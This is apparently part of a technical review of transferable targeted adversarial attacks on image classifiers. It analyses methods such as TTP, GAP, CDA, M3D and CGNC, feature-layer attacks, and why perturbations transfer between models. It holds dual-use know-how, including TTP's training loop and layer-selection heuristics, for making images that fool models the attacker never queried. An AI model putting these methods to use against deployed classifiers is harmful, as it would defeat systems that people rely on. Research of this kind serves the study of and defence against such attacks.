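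A second feature, such as an animal's position in the picture, may have the same distribution in both groups and be independent of the first. It then cancels out of the ratio, so the attacker doesn't need to copy it, which is an advantage over matching one target picture. But the objective also doesn't push an abnormal value of this feature back toward normal, and a real auxiliary network has had little data to guide its output at such values. Biggio and colleagues added their density term to correct this weakness.

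So the auxiliary network captures which features distinguish the target class from the rest. It does not capture how common a set of features is, or make the altered images as varied as real members of the class. The feature-disrupting variant is even further from matching the distribution, because it rewards distance from the source in any direction, yet it was the most successful of the three. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the attack transfers because its features are typical of the class.

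The hidden layer still matters despite this objection, because the auxiliary boundary differs from the surrogate's own. Inkawhich and colleagues compared the auxiliary networks' ten-class predictions with the surrogate's on 500 images. The two agreed only weakly at the layers where attacks transferred best, and agreement rose sharply at later layers. Attacking at the layers that transfer best therefore avoids much of what is specific to the surrogate's final processing. The method can accurately be called a "hidden boundary attack", but it still differs from an attack on the output.

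The published tests do not show how much the class model itself matters. Their baselines are boundary attacks on the output and, in the ten-class test, the Activation Attack, which matches a single image. A baseline that used the same layer and solver but aimed at the class mean or a density estimate would isolate the class model's effect better.

Another approach puts the missing density back. By Bayes' rule,

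$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) + \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

A classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$ and so supplies only the first term on the right. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, fine-tune the surrogate so that the gradient of its $\log p(y \mid x)$ comes as close as possible to the gradient on the left. They do not know the true density, but integration by parts removes it from the squared difference. Apart from a constant, what remains is the average over training images of

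$$\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\|_2^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the surrogate's own probability and the last part is the sum of its curvatures along each pixel value.

They then run an ordinary classification-loss attack on the new surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, untargeted success on VGG19 rose from 53.0% to 98.3%. In a targeted example with twice the usual budget, an image of a tree frog visibly took on the texture of corn. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to the match with the data distribution. But the first term of their penalty also directly shrinks the surrogate's gradients, so a smoother surrogate may account for part of the gain.

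### What the auxiliary networks cost

The attack requires a separate auxiliary network for each combination of layer and target class. An attacker with one target class and one layer needs a single network, or two for the source-lowering variant. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes at five layers requires 5,000 networks, and a different surrogate requires a new set.

The networks in the original attack have few layers but many weights. The chosen layer of ResNet-50 has 1,024 channels on a 14-by-14 grid, or 200,704 features. Connecting each of these to 200 hidden units takes about 40 million weights, more than the roughly 26 million in ResNet-50. In the follow-up, Inkawhich and colleagues switched to two small convolutional layers and a single linear output, which need about 1.3 million weights for the same features.

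Each of the newer networks trains on 8,000 batches of 64 images, with half the images drawn from the target class. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, so training uses each target image about 200 times. The networks are independent, so an attacker can train them in parallel. They add little to the attack's own running time.

Choosing the layers takes extra computation because the attacker needs auxiliary networks at every candidate layer. Inkawhich and colleagues started with the best single layer and added whichever other layer helped most, up to five. They tested each choice on 200 images against a second model that stood in for the victim. They did this once per surrogate and used the same layers for every other ImageNet victim.

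For these reasons, Zhao and colleagues and *Everywhere Attack* both call the method resource-intensive. By comparison, Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning takes eight hours per pass through ImageNet on one GPU, or 160 hours for the 20 passes they use, but it covers all 1,000 classes at once.

Labelled data may be a bigger obstacle than computation. A reviewer of the follow-up by Inkawhich and colleagues called the comparison with boundary attacks unfair, because those attacks use only the trained surrogate, while the auxiliary networks also need its training images. This objection is strongest for ImageNet, where anyone can download a trained classifier. For a task with no public model, an attacker has to collect labelled images to train a surrogate and can reuse them for the auxiliary networks.

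## Training a generator to match a target class

Most of the image attacks described so far optimise each image separately. An attacker can instead train a generator that outputs a perturbation for any image in a single pass. Training is slow but happens only once, and the attacker no longer needs the surrogate afterwards.

In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) trained a generator mainly to make attacks faster. Their generator took 0.28 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, while they reported several minutes for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

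A generator may also produce adversarial examples that transfer better than those from a per-image attack. Its weights have to work for tens of thousands of images, so it cannot rely on features peculiar to any one of them. Naseer and colleagues argue that an attack optimised on a single image cannot find such general patterns. This advantage comes from training on many images and does not depend on the loss, so a comparison between a generator and a per-image attack is weak evidence about their objectives.

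### Two generators with boundary losses

GAP, the method of Poursaeed and colleagues, trains the generator against a fixed surrogate. It shrinks the generator's output to fit the perturbation budget, adds it to the image and passes the result to the surrogate. The loss is the logarithm of the cross-entropy for the target class, and GAP backpropagates its gradient through the surrogate to the generator's weights.

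Taking the logarithm of the cross-entropy counteracts its vanishing gradient. At a target probability of 0.9975, for example, the cross-entropy and the size of its gradient with respect to the target's logit are both about 0.0025. The logarithm divides the gradient by the cross-entropy, so the size of the resulting gradient stays close to 1.

GAP changed each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels and made Inception-v3, the surrogate it was trained against, output the target label for 89.1% of images, averaged over ten random target classes. A variant that adds the same pattern to every image succeeded 52.0% of the time, and its patterns visibly resembled the target class. So even a boundary loss can produce features typical of a class if the same perturbation has to work on many images.

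Before TTP, Naseer and colleagues introduced CDA, another method for training generators, in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019). Its generator can learn from paintings, comics or medical scans as readily as from photographs. For untargeted attacks, CDA subtracts the surrogate's logits for the clean image from those for the perturbed one before computing cross-entropy. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and paintings as training images, this subtraction raised the error rate on VGG-16 from 79.2% to 87.0%.

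CDA's targeted loss is a different formula:

$$L = H\big(f(x'),\, t\big) + H\big(f(x),\, y\big),$$

where $H$ is cross-entropy, $f$ the surrogate, $x'$ the perturbed image, $t$ the target class and $y$ the true class. The last term contains only the clean image and a fixed surrogate. Nothing the generator does can change it, so it contributes no gradient. As written, then, CDA's targeted loss trains the generator in the same way as plain cross-entropy, and any targeted advantage over GAP must come from other details of the training.

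### The training loop of TTP

Naseer and colleagues object that GAP and CDA learn about the target class only through the surrogate's class boundaries. Their Transferable Targeted Perturbations, or TTP, also uses photographs of the target class. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of source images from any class, and an equally large batch of target photographs.
2. Make an altered copy of each source image by randomly rotating, cropping, flipping or recolouring it.
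3. Pass the originals and the copies through the generator, then smooth and clip its output.
4. Pass the perturbed images, the perturbed copies and the target photographs through the surrogate.
5. Compute three losses from the surrogate's outputs, add them up, and update the generator's weights. The surrogate's weights stay fixed.

TTP's generator $G$ outputs a complete image instead of a perturbation. The smoothing and clipping step turns this into a valid adversarial example:

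$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\min\big(x+\epsilon,\ \max(W * G(x),\ x-\epsilon)\big)\Big).$$

Here $W$ is a slight Gaussian blur over 3-by-3 blocks of pixels, which removes very fine patterns. The other operations clip the result to the budget and the valid range, as the momentum solver does.

GAP scales down the whole perturbation to fit the budget, while clipping reduces only the values that exceed it. If the raw changes at two pixel values are 80 and 8 levels and the budget is 16, GAP multiplies both by 0.2, leaving 16 and 1.6. Clipping leaves 16 and 8, so one extreme value does not weaken the perturbation elsewhere.

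### A two-way divergence

TTP's main loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same components,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that a surrogate has three classes: dog, tractor and snowmobile. For a perturbed picture of a dog it outputs $p = (0.30,\ 0.20,\ 0.50)$, and for a target photograph of a snowmobile it outputs $q = (0.02,\ 0.08,\ 0.90)$. Then

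$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) &= 0.30\log\tfrac{0.30}{0.02} + 0.20\log\tfrac{0.20}{0.08} + 0.50\log\tfrac{0.50}{0.90} \\
&\approx 0.81 + 0.18 - 0.29 = 0.70, \\
\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) &\approx -0.05 - 0.07 + 0.53 \approx 0.40 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The two directions give different values, so Naseer and colleagues add them together, which makes 1.10 here. Over a batch of $N$ images the loss is

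$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q_i) + \mathrm{KL}(q_i\,\|\,p_i)\Big],$$

where $p_i$ is the softmax of the surrogate's output for the $i$-th perturbed image and $q_i$ the same for the $i$-th target photograph. A further loss applies this formula to the perturbed copies, so the generator has to find patterns that still work after a rotation or a change of colour.

The remaining loss compares similarities within the batch. TTP computes the cosine similarity between the surrogate's outputs for every pair of target photographs, and for every pairing of a perturbed image with a perturbed copy. A softmax turns each row of cosines into probabilities, and the loss is again the two-way divergence between corresponding rows of the two matrices.

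This term is milder than it looks because cosines lie between −1 and 1, so no probability in a row can be more than about 7.4 times another. Adding the same amount to every cosine in a row also leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, cosines of 1.0 and 0.6 give probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, as do cosines of 0.7 and 0.3. The term therefore matches differences in similarity rather than the similarities themselves.

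### What the main loss compares

Naseer and colleagues use a loss that averages the divergences between randomly paired images, where each $p_i$ and $q_i$ is a distribution over the components of one image's output. This is narrower than their stated objective of matching the distribution of perturbed images to that of the target class, because the loss does not compare how the two sets of images are spread out.

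The consequences follow from a short calculation. Take one perturbed image with output $p$, and average its loss over all the target photographs that it might be paired with. Write $\bar q$ for the ordinary average of their outputs and $g$ for their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. Then

$$\text{average loss} = \mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g) + \text{constant}.$$

Only $p$ on the right-hand side depends on the source image, so every source image has the same ideal output, which is a compromise between two averages of the target class.

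Suppose that half the photographs of the target class give an output of (0.8, 0.2) and the other half give (0.2, 0.8). If the perturbed images had the same mixture of outputs, the two distributions would match perfectly, yet the average loss would be 0.83, because half of the random pairs would not match. If every perturbed image gave (0.5, 0.5), an output that no target photograph has, the loss would fall to 0.42. Optimal transport, which pairs up two sets so that the total difference between paired items is as small as possible, would give the matching mixture the lower loss. TTP's main loss thus resembles the mean matching of the two-number example more than full distribution matching.

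It is also close to a boundary loss when the surrogate is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, because the output is then the 1,000 class scores. Cross-entropy for the target class equals $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ with $q = (0, 0, 1)$. TTP replaces this hard label with a soft one taken from a real photograph. The table gives the gradient of each loss with respect to the three logits in the snowmobile example. A descent step lowers logits with positive gradients and raises those with negative ones.

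| Loss | Dog | Tractor | Snowmobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.40 |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.60 | 0.04 | −0.64 |
| Both directions together | 0.88 | 0.16 | −1.04 |

All four losses raise the snowmobile logit and lower the dog and tractor logits. Cross-entropy lowers the dog logit 1.5 times as strongly as the tractor logit. TTP's loss lowers it more than five times as strongly, because its soft label reflects that a real snowmobile looks slightly like a tractor and hardly at all like a dog. TTP's loss also stops raising the snowmobile logit when the snowmobile's probability reaches 0.90, whereas cross-entropy keeps raising it as the probability approaches 1.

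With a supervised surrogate, TTP's main loss is a boundary objective with soft labels. These labels contain information about the class that a class index lacks, but the generator still receives that information through the surrogate's final scores.

### A surrogate trained without labels

Naseer and colleagues answer part of this objection well. They also trained TTP on features from MoCo, a method that teaches a network to give similar features to two altered versions of one picture and different features to different pictures. MoCo uses no labels, so the network has no classes or class boundaries. TTP applies the softmax directly to the feature vector.

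The resulting TTP generator transferred to ordinary classifiers better than GAP and CDA did, even though those methods used a surrogate trained on labelled images. TTP therefore does not need class boundaries to move images towards the target class.

The calculation above holds for any softmax output, so the ideal in the MoCo test is still one compromise vector. The test therefore does not show that matching the spread of a class matters. It also still relies partly on human labelling, because the target photographs came from a single ImageNet class, which people had already sorted.

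### How much each part contributes

In an ablation, Naseer and colleagues added the parts of TTP one at a time. They chose a hard case, in which the surrogate was ResNet-50 and the victim was a VGG-16 trained on stylised ImageNet, whose pictures have the textures of paintings. The two-way divergence alone succeeded more than twice as often as GAP and CDA. Smoothing raised the success rate further, the altered copies brought another large gain, and the similarity loss added a little more. After one pass through the training images, the full method already outperformed GAP and CDA trained for 20 passes.

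The effect of the altered copies varies greatly between target classes. These are targeted success rates from ResNet-50, for five of the ten classes tested and for the average of all ten:

| Target class | VGG-16, without copies | VGG-16, with copies | Stylised VGG-16, without | Stylised VGG-16, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippopotamus | 43.9% | 94.9% | 40.9% | 68.7% |
| Snowmobile | 41.3% | 70.4% | 6.2% | 35.4% |
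| French bulldog | 49.0% | 63.7% | 0.5% | 11.6% |
| Parachute | 89.4% | 89.8% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Grey owl | 56.5% | 56.7% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Average of ten | 63.5% | 78.8% | 17.8% | 30.3% |

Some of this gain may come from the similarity loss, since it is defined on the copies. The copies play the same role for a generator as random resizing does for a per-image attack, and they would work with any loss.

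The ablation doesn't include a generator trained with plain cross-entropy but otherwise identical to TTP. In *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022) trained nearly the same thing as a baseline for their own method. They trained this generator against one fixed ResNet-50, apparently with cross-entropy alone, and used TTP's generator design and its smoothing and clipping step. It averaged 77.6% targeted success over four ordinary victim models, compared with 79.7% for TTP and 64.2% for GAP.

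A well-tuned generator trained with a boundary loss may therefore recover most of TTP's lead over GAP. The comparison is imperfect, because Zhao, Chu and colleagues took the TTP and GAP figures from Naseer and colleagues but describe the choice of target classes differently. TTP also kept a clearer lead against a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images (30.2% to 24.2%).

### Surrogates that disagree

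Zhao, Chu and colleagues improve the boundary loss by changing the surrogate. They prove that the attack's error on an unseen victim is at most its error on the surrogate, plus the largest disagreement between any two accurate classifiers on the adversarial examples, plus a minor term. An attacker can try to reduce the first two terms without access to the victim.

M3D continues training two copies of the surrogate model to classify clean images correctly while disagreeing as much as possible on the generator's images. The generator learns to make both copies output the target label and to reduce their disagreement.

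The two-number example shows why this could help. Suppose the surrogates are the two models whose boundaries tilt in opposite directions. Moving straight along $a$ raises the lower of their two scores the most, and with a budget of 2.5 it ends at (2.5, 0), the same point that mean matching reaches. A boundary loss on surrogates that disagree can therefore find the direction they share without any description of the class.

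With ResNet-50, the average over the four victims rose from 77.6% to 80.4% with two trainable surrogates, and to 93.6% when the surrogates were also trained to disagree. Most of the gain therefore came from the disagreement. The proof gives weaker support than these results because two networks of the same design can only approximate the largest disagreement among all accurate classifiers. M3D also needs labelled training images from every class to keep its surrogates accurate.

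### The price of one generator per class

TTP needs a separate generator for every target class. Each one trains for 20 epochs on 50,000 source images and 1,300 photographs of the target class. The source images do not have to resemble the images under attack, and generators trained on paintings transferred almost as well.

Training one generator sends two million perturbed images through the surrogate, counting the altered copies. A per-image attack with 300 steps makes as many passes to attack about 6,700 images. By this rough measure, which leaves out the generator's own computation, a generator saves work only if the attacker wants to push more than about 6,700 images towards one class. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 1,000 generators and 20,000 epochs. Sun and colleagues found even 200 TTP generators too demanding to train and trained ten for their comparison.

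The density-based method of Zhu and colleagues, which fine-tunes the surrogate once and then attacks each image separately, avoids this cost. It borrows its reasoning from Langevin dynamics, a procedure that turns an arbitrary starting image into a random sample from a class:

$$x_{k} = x_{k-1} + \alpha\,\nabla_x \log p(x_{k-1}\mid y) + \sqrt{2\alpha}\; z_k ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $z_k$ is fresh random noise. Each step moves the image towards where class $y$ is denser, and the noise keeps the results as varied as the class. A targeted attack on the fine-tuned surrogate follows roughly the same gradient.

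Zhu and colleagues make the fine-tuning feasible by estimating the penalty's sum of curvatures from a single random direction per image. Computing the full sum for a 224-by-224 colour image would take a separate calculation for each of its 150,528 pixel values. The estimate takes the same number of calculations whatever the image's size.

Their attack omits the noise, however, so the image moves towards regions of higher density instead of becoming a random member of the class. An attacker who only wants the target label does not need that randomness, but without it the method, like TTP, does not reproduce the variety of the target class. It still produces recognisable features. Starting from a plain grey image with no limit on the perturbation, the attack produced patterns that looked like the target class when it used the fine-tuned surrogate, and something closer to noise when it used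 the original.

### One generator for many classes

Another way to reduce training is to give the generator the target class as an input. *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to MAN, a generator that can target all 1,000 ImageNet classes but whose attacks transfer poorly. The later method C-GSP splits the classes into 20 groups of 50 and trains one generator for each group.

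Both methods give the generator only a class number or its equivalent. Fang and colleagues instead use a phrase such as "a photo of a sea lion", which they convert into a feature vector with CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions. Their generator, CGNC, combines this vector with the input image's features at several layers. One generator can handle 200 classes, so five cover ImageNet's 1,000.

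With eight target classes and ResNet-152 as the surrogate, CGNC made DenseNet-121 predict the target class for 85.7% of images, compared with 64.2% for C-GSP. Fang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the text, which they say helps the generator learn the distribution of the target class. In their ablation, however, replacing class numbers with text raised the average success rate across four victim models only from 57.4% to 59.2%. Adding cross-attention, which feeds the text into the later part of the generator, raised it to 65.4%.

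CGNC trains its generator with plain cross-entropy and uses no photographs of the target class. An attacker can also fine-tune the generator for a single class over five more epochs, randomly masking patches of the perturbation so that it does not depend on one region of the image. Covering eight classes this way takes 50 epochs in total, compared with 160 for eight TTP generators. With ResNet-152 as the source model, the fine-tuned version beat TTP on all six victim models, which is further evidence that a generator trained with a boundary loss can transfer well.

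Sun and colleagues train a generator with a feature-point objective, giving it a target picture instead of a label. The loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the features of the perturbed image and those of the target picture, plus half the same quantity for the perturbation alone. The second term encourages the perturbation to have features similar to the target's without the source image. Even for classes absent from training, the generator's perturbations transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-19 for 26.0% of images.

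The choice of training classes also affects the attack's success. When Sun and colleagues chose classes whose average features were far apart rather than random ones, the success rate on ResNet-152 rose by 16.5 percentage points for classes seen in training. Increasing the number of training classes from 200 to 500 brought little further benefit for classes not seen in training.

Work on generators for many classes continued in 2025. *Dual-Flow* (2025) shares one generator across classes, likewise citing the excessive resources needed to train separate ones. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) revisits how to feed in the target label and uses a two-dimensional array to guide the generator.

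### When the target photographs mislead

A generator learns the features that the surrogate extracts from the target photographs, and these may not belong to the target object. Naseer and colleagues trained two generators to target "snowmobile", one with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and one with the larger DenseNet-169. With no limit on the perturbation, the first generator produced mainly the snowmobile's blades, and the second produced the pine trees in the background. A victim model that doesn't use the trees for classification would be unlikely to classify the second pattern as "snowmobile".

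Naseer and colleagues reduce this risk by training the generator against several related surrogates at once. Using four ResNets instead of one raised average success from 78.8% to 89.1% on the ordinary VGG-16 and from 30.3% to 53.6% on the stylised VGG-16. But this works only if the surrogates rely on different clues, and every surrogate may rely on pine trees, for example, if nearly all the photographs contain them.

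Stray errors in the target set should do less harm to TTP than a shared bias, because averaging reduces the effect of a single bad photograph but preserves anything the photographs have in common. Suppose there are only two classes, and the classifier gives the target a probability of 0.99 for nine photographs in ten and 0.001 for the tenth, which is mislabelled. The two averages in the earlier formula are then about 0.89 and 0.97, so the ideal output still clearly favours the target.

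A varied class is harder to match. If its photographs fall into two distinct groups, TTP's main loss favours an output between them, as in the calculation with (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). For some classes, this compromise may be a poor example of either group. No published test of TTP isolates this effect. TTP's success does vary widely by class, but differences in variety are only one possible reason. In transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it reached the target class "lipstick" for 95.2% of images and "rapeseed" for 49.6%.

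Sun and colleagues tried between 1 and 1,300 target images per class and got the best results with 325. They suggest that smaller sets miss some of the class's variety, while larger ones include more unclear images. They prefer images with a low classification loss, which keeps out the unclear ones but may also exclude unusual members of the class that the surrogate classifies poorly.

An attacker may also have no suitable photographs. Fang and colleagues point out that TTP cannot target a class that is missing from the attacker's data. A generator with a boundary loss needs only a surrogate that recognises the class. The choice of surrogate can also cancel TTP's advantage. In their tests, TTP did worse than GAP on four of six victims with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, but better on all six with ResNet-152.

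## Why a perturbation made on one model works on another

A transfer attack works only if the surrogate and victim models share certain properties, which differ by objective. A boundary objective transfers only if the two models' decision boundaries lie in similar directions from the original image and, in a targeted attack, the same class lies beyond them. A feature-point objective transfers only if both models respond similarly to the features of a single image. A distribution objective transfers only if both models associate the same patterns with the target class.

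### Where boundaries agree

Models trained on the same images agree closely on where an image's own class ends, but much less on which classes lie beyond it. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five ImageNet classifiers on 100 images that all five classified correctly. Untargeted examples crafted on one model fooled another 61% to 95% of the time, but targeted examples made another model give the chosen label at most 4% of the time. The typical change was about 23 brightness levels per colour value, so a small budget does not explain the targeted failures.

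Liu and colleagues then mapped the labels each model gave on a plane through the space of images, starting from a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis followed VGG-16's gradient, and the other followed a random direction at right angles to it. All five models labelled a small area around the original correctly, and the edges of these areas nearly coincided. Farther out the labels differed, even among three ResNets. No model gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels anywhere on the plane, so no perturbation within it, however large, could produce most of the target labels. The maps cover only one image, but they are consistent with the success rates.

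Models can share target regions, which are areas of input space where they all give the attacker's chosen label. When Liu and colleagues crafted targeted examples on four models at once, with somewhat larger changes, a held-out fifth model gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of images. On a slice of input space along one of these perturbations, the held-out ResNet-101 had a smaller target region than the other four models, but with almost the same centre. Attacks that used a boundary loss on one surrogate rarely found such a region.

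They found that the gradients of different models for the same image were almost at right angles, which seems hard to reconcile with any transfer. In the formula of Demontis and colleagues, a small step along one model's gradient has no effect on the other model if the cosine between the two gradients is exactly zero.

A perturbation can fool a model even when its cosine with the gradient is small. Tramèr and colleagues searched for sets of perturbations that all fool a model and are all at right angles to one another. The squared cosines between the gradient and the perturbations in such a set cannot add up to more than 1, so if $k$ perturbations have equal cosines with the gradient, each cosine is at most $1/\sqrt{k}$. For a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, they found 44 such directions on average, each more than 80° from the gradient, and all of them changed the predicted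 label.

About 25 of the 44 directions also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Two convolutional networks shared fewer directions. About 15 fooled the first, and only two of those also fooled the second.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) also finds that a network has many directions with a boundary nearby. It orders these directions by distance to the boundary and finds that the distance rises smoothly, with most of the growth in the first few. An attack can therefore cross the boundary without finding the direction in which it is closest.

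Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries. In the direction of an adversarial example, an ordinary network's boundary was on average 1.64 from a digit and 0.32 from another network's boundary. The gap between the boundaries was 0.63 if the second network had trained on adversarial examples. The perturbations in these tests had length 5, which is more than enough to cross both boundaries. Boundaries were also close together in random directions and towards the nearest digit of another class, except when the surrogate was a support vector machine.

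These tests counted any wrong label as a success. In a further experiment, closer to the idea of a shared target class, Tramèr and colleagues moved 3s towards the average 7, and 7s towards the average 3, without using any model to choose the direction.

| Victim | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic model | 99.3% | 51% |
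| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

With only two classes, every error is also a targeted success. Shifting images by the difference between the class means therefore transfers to very different models, as in the two-number example, though it transfers least well to the convolutional network. Tramèr and colleagues show that this shift is sure to make a model misclassify some images if it produces roughly a shift between the class means at the model's last layer. Of the four models, only the convolutional network did not meet this condition.

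Matching features does not necessarily solve the problem that Liu and colleagues found. When Inkawhich and colleagues tested their Activation Attack on ImageNet, examples crafted on DenseNet-121 made ResNet-50 mislabel 80.6% of images, compared with 47.8% for the momentum boundary attack. The targeted success rates were 2.6% and 2.3%, respectively. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that the models share the direction to a nearby boundary but not the overall layout of the classes.

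### How the choice of layer affects transfer

How well the Activation Attack and the Feature Distribution Attack transfer depends heavily on the layer they start from. Both can start from any layer, so researchers can vary the layer and keep the rest of the attack fixed.

| Attack and dataset | Surrogate | Best layers for transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Attack, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | Deep layers, but not the output |
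| Activation Attack, CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | Middle layers |
| Activation Attack, ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | Early and middle layers |
| Feature Distribution Attack, ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | End of the third of four blocks |
| Feature Distribution Attack, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Near the end of the third of four groups |
| Feature Distribution Attack, ImageNet | VGG19 | A convolutional layer before the fully connected ones |

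In both sets of experiments, attack success varied with layer depth in nearly the same way for each victim model. An attacker can therefore choose a layer by testing on a second model of their own, then use that layer to attack a victim they have never queried.

The best layer also depends on the attacker's goal. In their work on feature distributions, Inkawhich and colleagues found that attacks from early layers caused many errors on the victim model but seldom produced the chosen label. Small changes to early features grow as they pass through the network, but not towards any particular class.

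To follow this process inside the victim, they trained auxiliary networks on the victim's own layers. For each layer, they recorded how much the attack raised the estimated probability of the target class, and called this the disruption. They compared three kinds of attack:

- Attacks from the first layers tested raised the probability mainly in early layers, and the effect faded with depth.
- Attacks on the output or the last layers raised it most in the surrogate's last layers, but not necessarily in the victim's.
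- Attacks from the best layer raised it throughout both models.

The largest rise in probability at any victim layer was about 80 percentage points with DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and about 40 with VGG19. These measurements are stronger evidence than the same ones on the surrogate, because the attack directly raises the probability at its chosen surrogate layer but does not optimise the victim's features. However, the measurements cover only ten classes and depend on auxiliary networks, which can assign high probability to features that no real target image has.

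### Explanations for the peak

Inkawhich and colleagues propose that a network's features change from being useful for the task to being specific to the model. Early layers do not yet represent classes. Middle layers represent them in a way that other networks share, and the last layers adapt this representation to the network's own classifier. The peak in targeted success would mark the transition from task-useful to model-specific features.

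This account fits the earlier finding that auxiliary networks at the best layers agree only weakly with the surrogate's output. It also fits maps of the pixels that most affect the auxiliary networks. In early layers these pixels are spread across the whole image, but around the best layers of DenseNet-121 they are concentrated in the regions that also matter at the output.

In the Activation Attack experiments, the layers that transferred best tended to produce perturbations that were smaller in the image but moved it farther along the two directions in which ordinary images vary most. This may help because accurate models can differ less in directions where the data vary a lot, as Tanay and Griffin's argument about tilted boundaries suggests. Inkawhich and colleagues call their analysis inconclusive, partly because the layer with the best-separated classes was not always the one that transferred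 best.

*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method that starts with a finished adversarial example, finds the direction in which it moved the features at one layer, and pushes the image further in that direction. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate on CIFAR-10, the third of four blocks worked best against all three victim models. The method cut one victim's accuracy to 27.5%, compared with 44.4% for a plain attack with the same total number of steps.

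The choice of layer has two opposing effects on transfer. In deeper layers, the first attack's feature direction is closer, as measured by angle, to one that fools several models at once. But fewer non-linear steps remain between a deep layer and the output, so the surrogate's boundary becomes straighter, and at the last layer it is exactly straight. The majority-vote boundary of many networks is probably not straight, so the surrogate's boundary becomes a worse approximation of it.

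To test this, they added three layers near the end of ResNet-18, either with or without non-linear functions after them. Late-layer attacks weakened less in the version with the non-linear functions. The drop after the peak may therefore come partly from the shape of the boundary, even if the late features are not specific to one model. Both explanations predict a peak in the middle layers, so observing one is not evidence for either over the other.

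If the proposal of Inkawhich and colleagues is right, the peak should also stay at the same layer when the victim changes or when only the loss changes. It mostly does stay when the victim changes, but when Huang and colleagues used GoogLeNet as the surrogate and started from Carlini and Wagner's attack, the best of 13 layers was the eighth, ninth or tenth depending on the victim. Changing the loss may also move the peak. On ImageNet, the Activation Attack seems to work best at earlier layers of DenseNet-121 than the Feature Distribution Attack does, although the Activation Attack's targeted success was too low to locate a peak reliably.

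The proposal also implies that the last layers should contribute little to transfer, but other results count against a strong version of this claim. Adding the output loss usually made the Feature Distribution Attack transfer better, and the logit loss can transfer well on its own when the attack runs for 300 steps. The layer sweeps stopped every attack after ten steps, so they probably underestimate how well attacks on the output transfer.

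A more precise test would compare victim models that share the surrogate's architecture with those that do not. If late features are specific to an architecture, changing the architecture should lower the success rate of late-layer attacks much more than that of middle-layer attacks.

### When the surrogate has no such class

If models share useful features even where they don't share decision boundaries, a feature attack should still work when the surrogate has never learned the target class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...* and directly compared an output loss with a feature loss.

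They grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, such as "lizard" and "snake", and gave 15 to the surrogates and the other 15 to the victims. The two sides shared no training images or labels. They divided the classes in two ways. In the easier division, each side had its own kinds of dog, cat and vehicle. In the harder one, all the dogs went to the surrogates and all the cats to the victims.

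The attacker first runs ordinary images from each of the surrogate's classes through the victim model and records its predictions. If the victim often classifies lizards as snakes, "lizard" can stand in for "snake". The attacker then perturbs an image towards "lizard" on the surrogate, and the attack succeeds if the victim classifies the result as "snake". Recording the predictions takes some queries, but only with unaltered images, and the attacker needs to do it only once. The pattern of predictions was much the same for victims with different architectures, so it seems to depend mainly on the data.

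The output-loss attack used cross-entropy for the stand-in class, with momentum. The feature-loss attack was the feature-disrupting attack, applied at four layers of each surrogate. Both attacks used ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 together as surrogates, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The table gives targeted success rates averaged over six victims. The first five pairs are from the easier division and the last three are from the harder one.

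| Stand-in class → target class | Output loss | Feature loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel → terrier or retriever | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| Small vehicle → large vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Lizard → snake | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Spider → beetle | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Boat → large vehicle | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Train → large vehicle | 8.1% | 44.8% |
| Insect → spider | 7.0% | 44.4% |
| Musical instrument → clothing | 8.5% | 8.2% |

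The simple average rates across the 11 easier pairs are 7.3% for the output loss and 32.5% for the feature loss. Across the 10 harder pairs, they are 5.2% and 21.1%. The feature loss had the higher rate for every pair except the last in the table.

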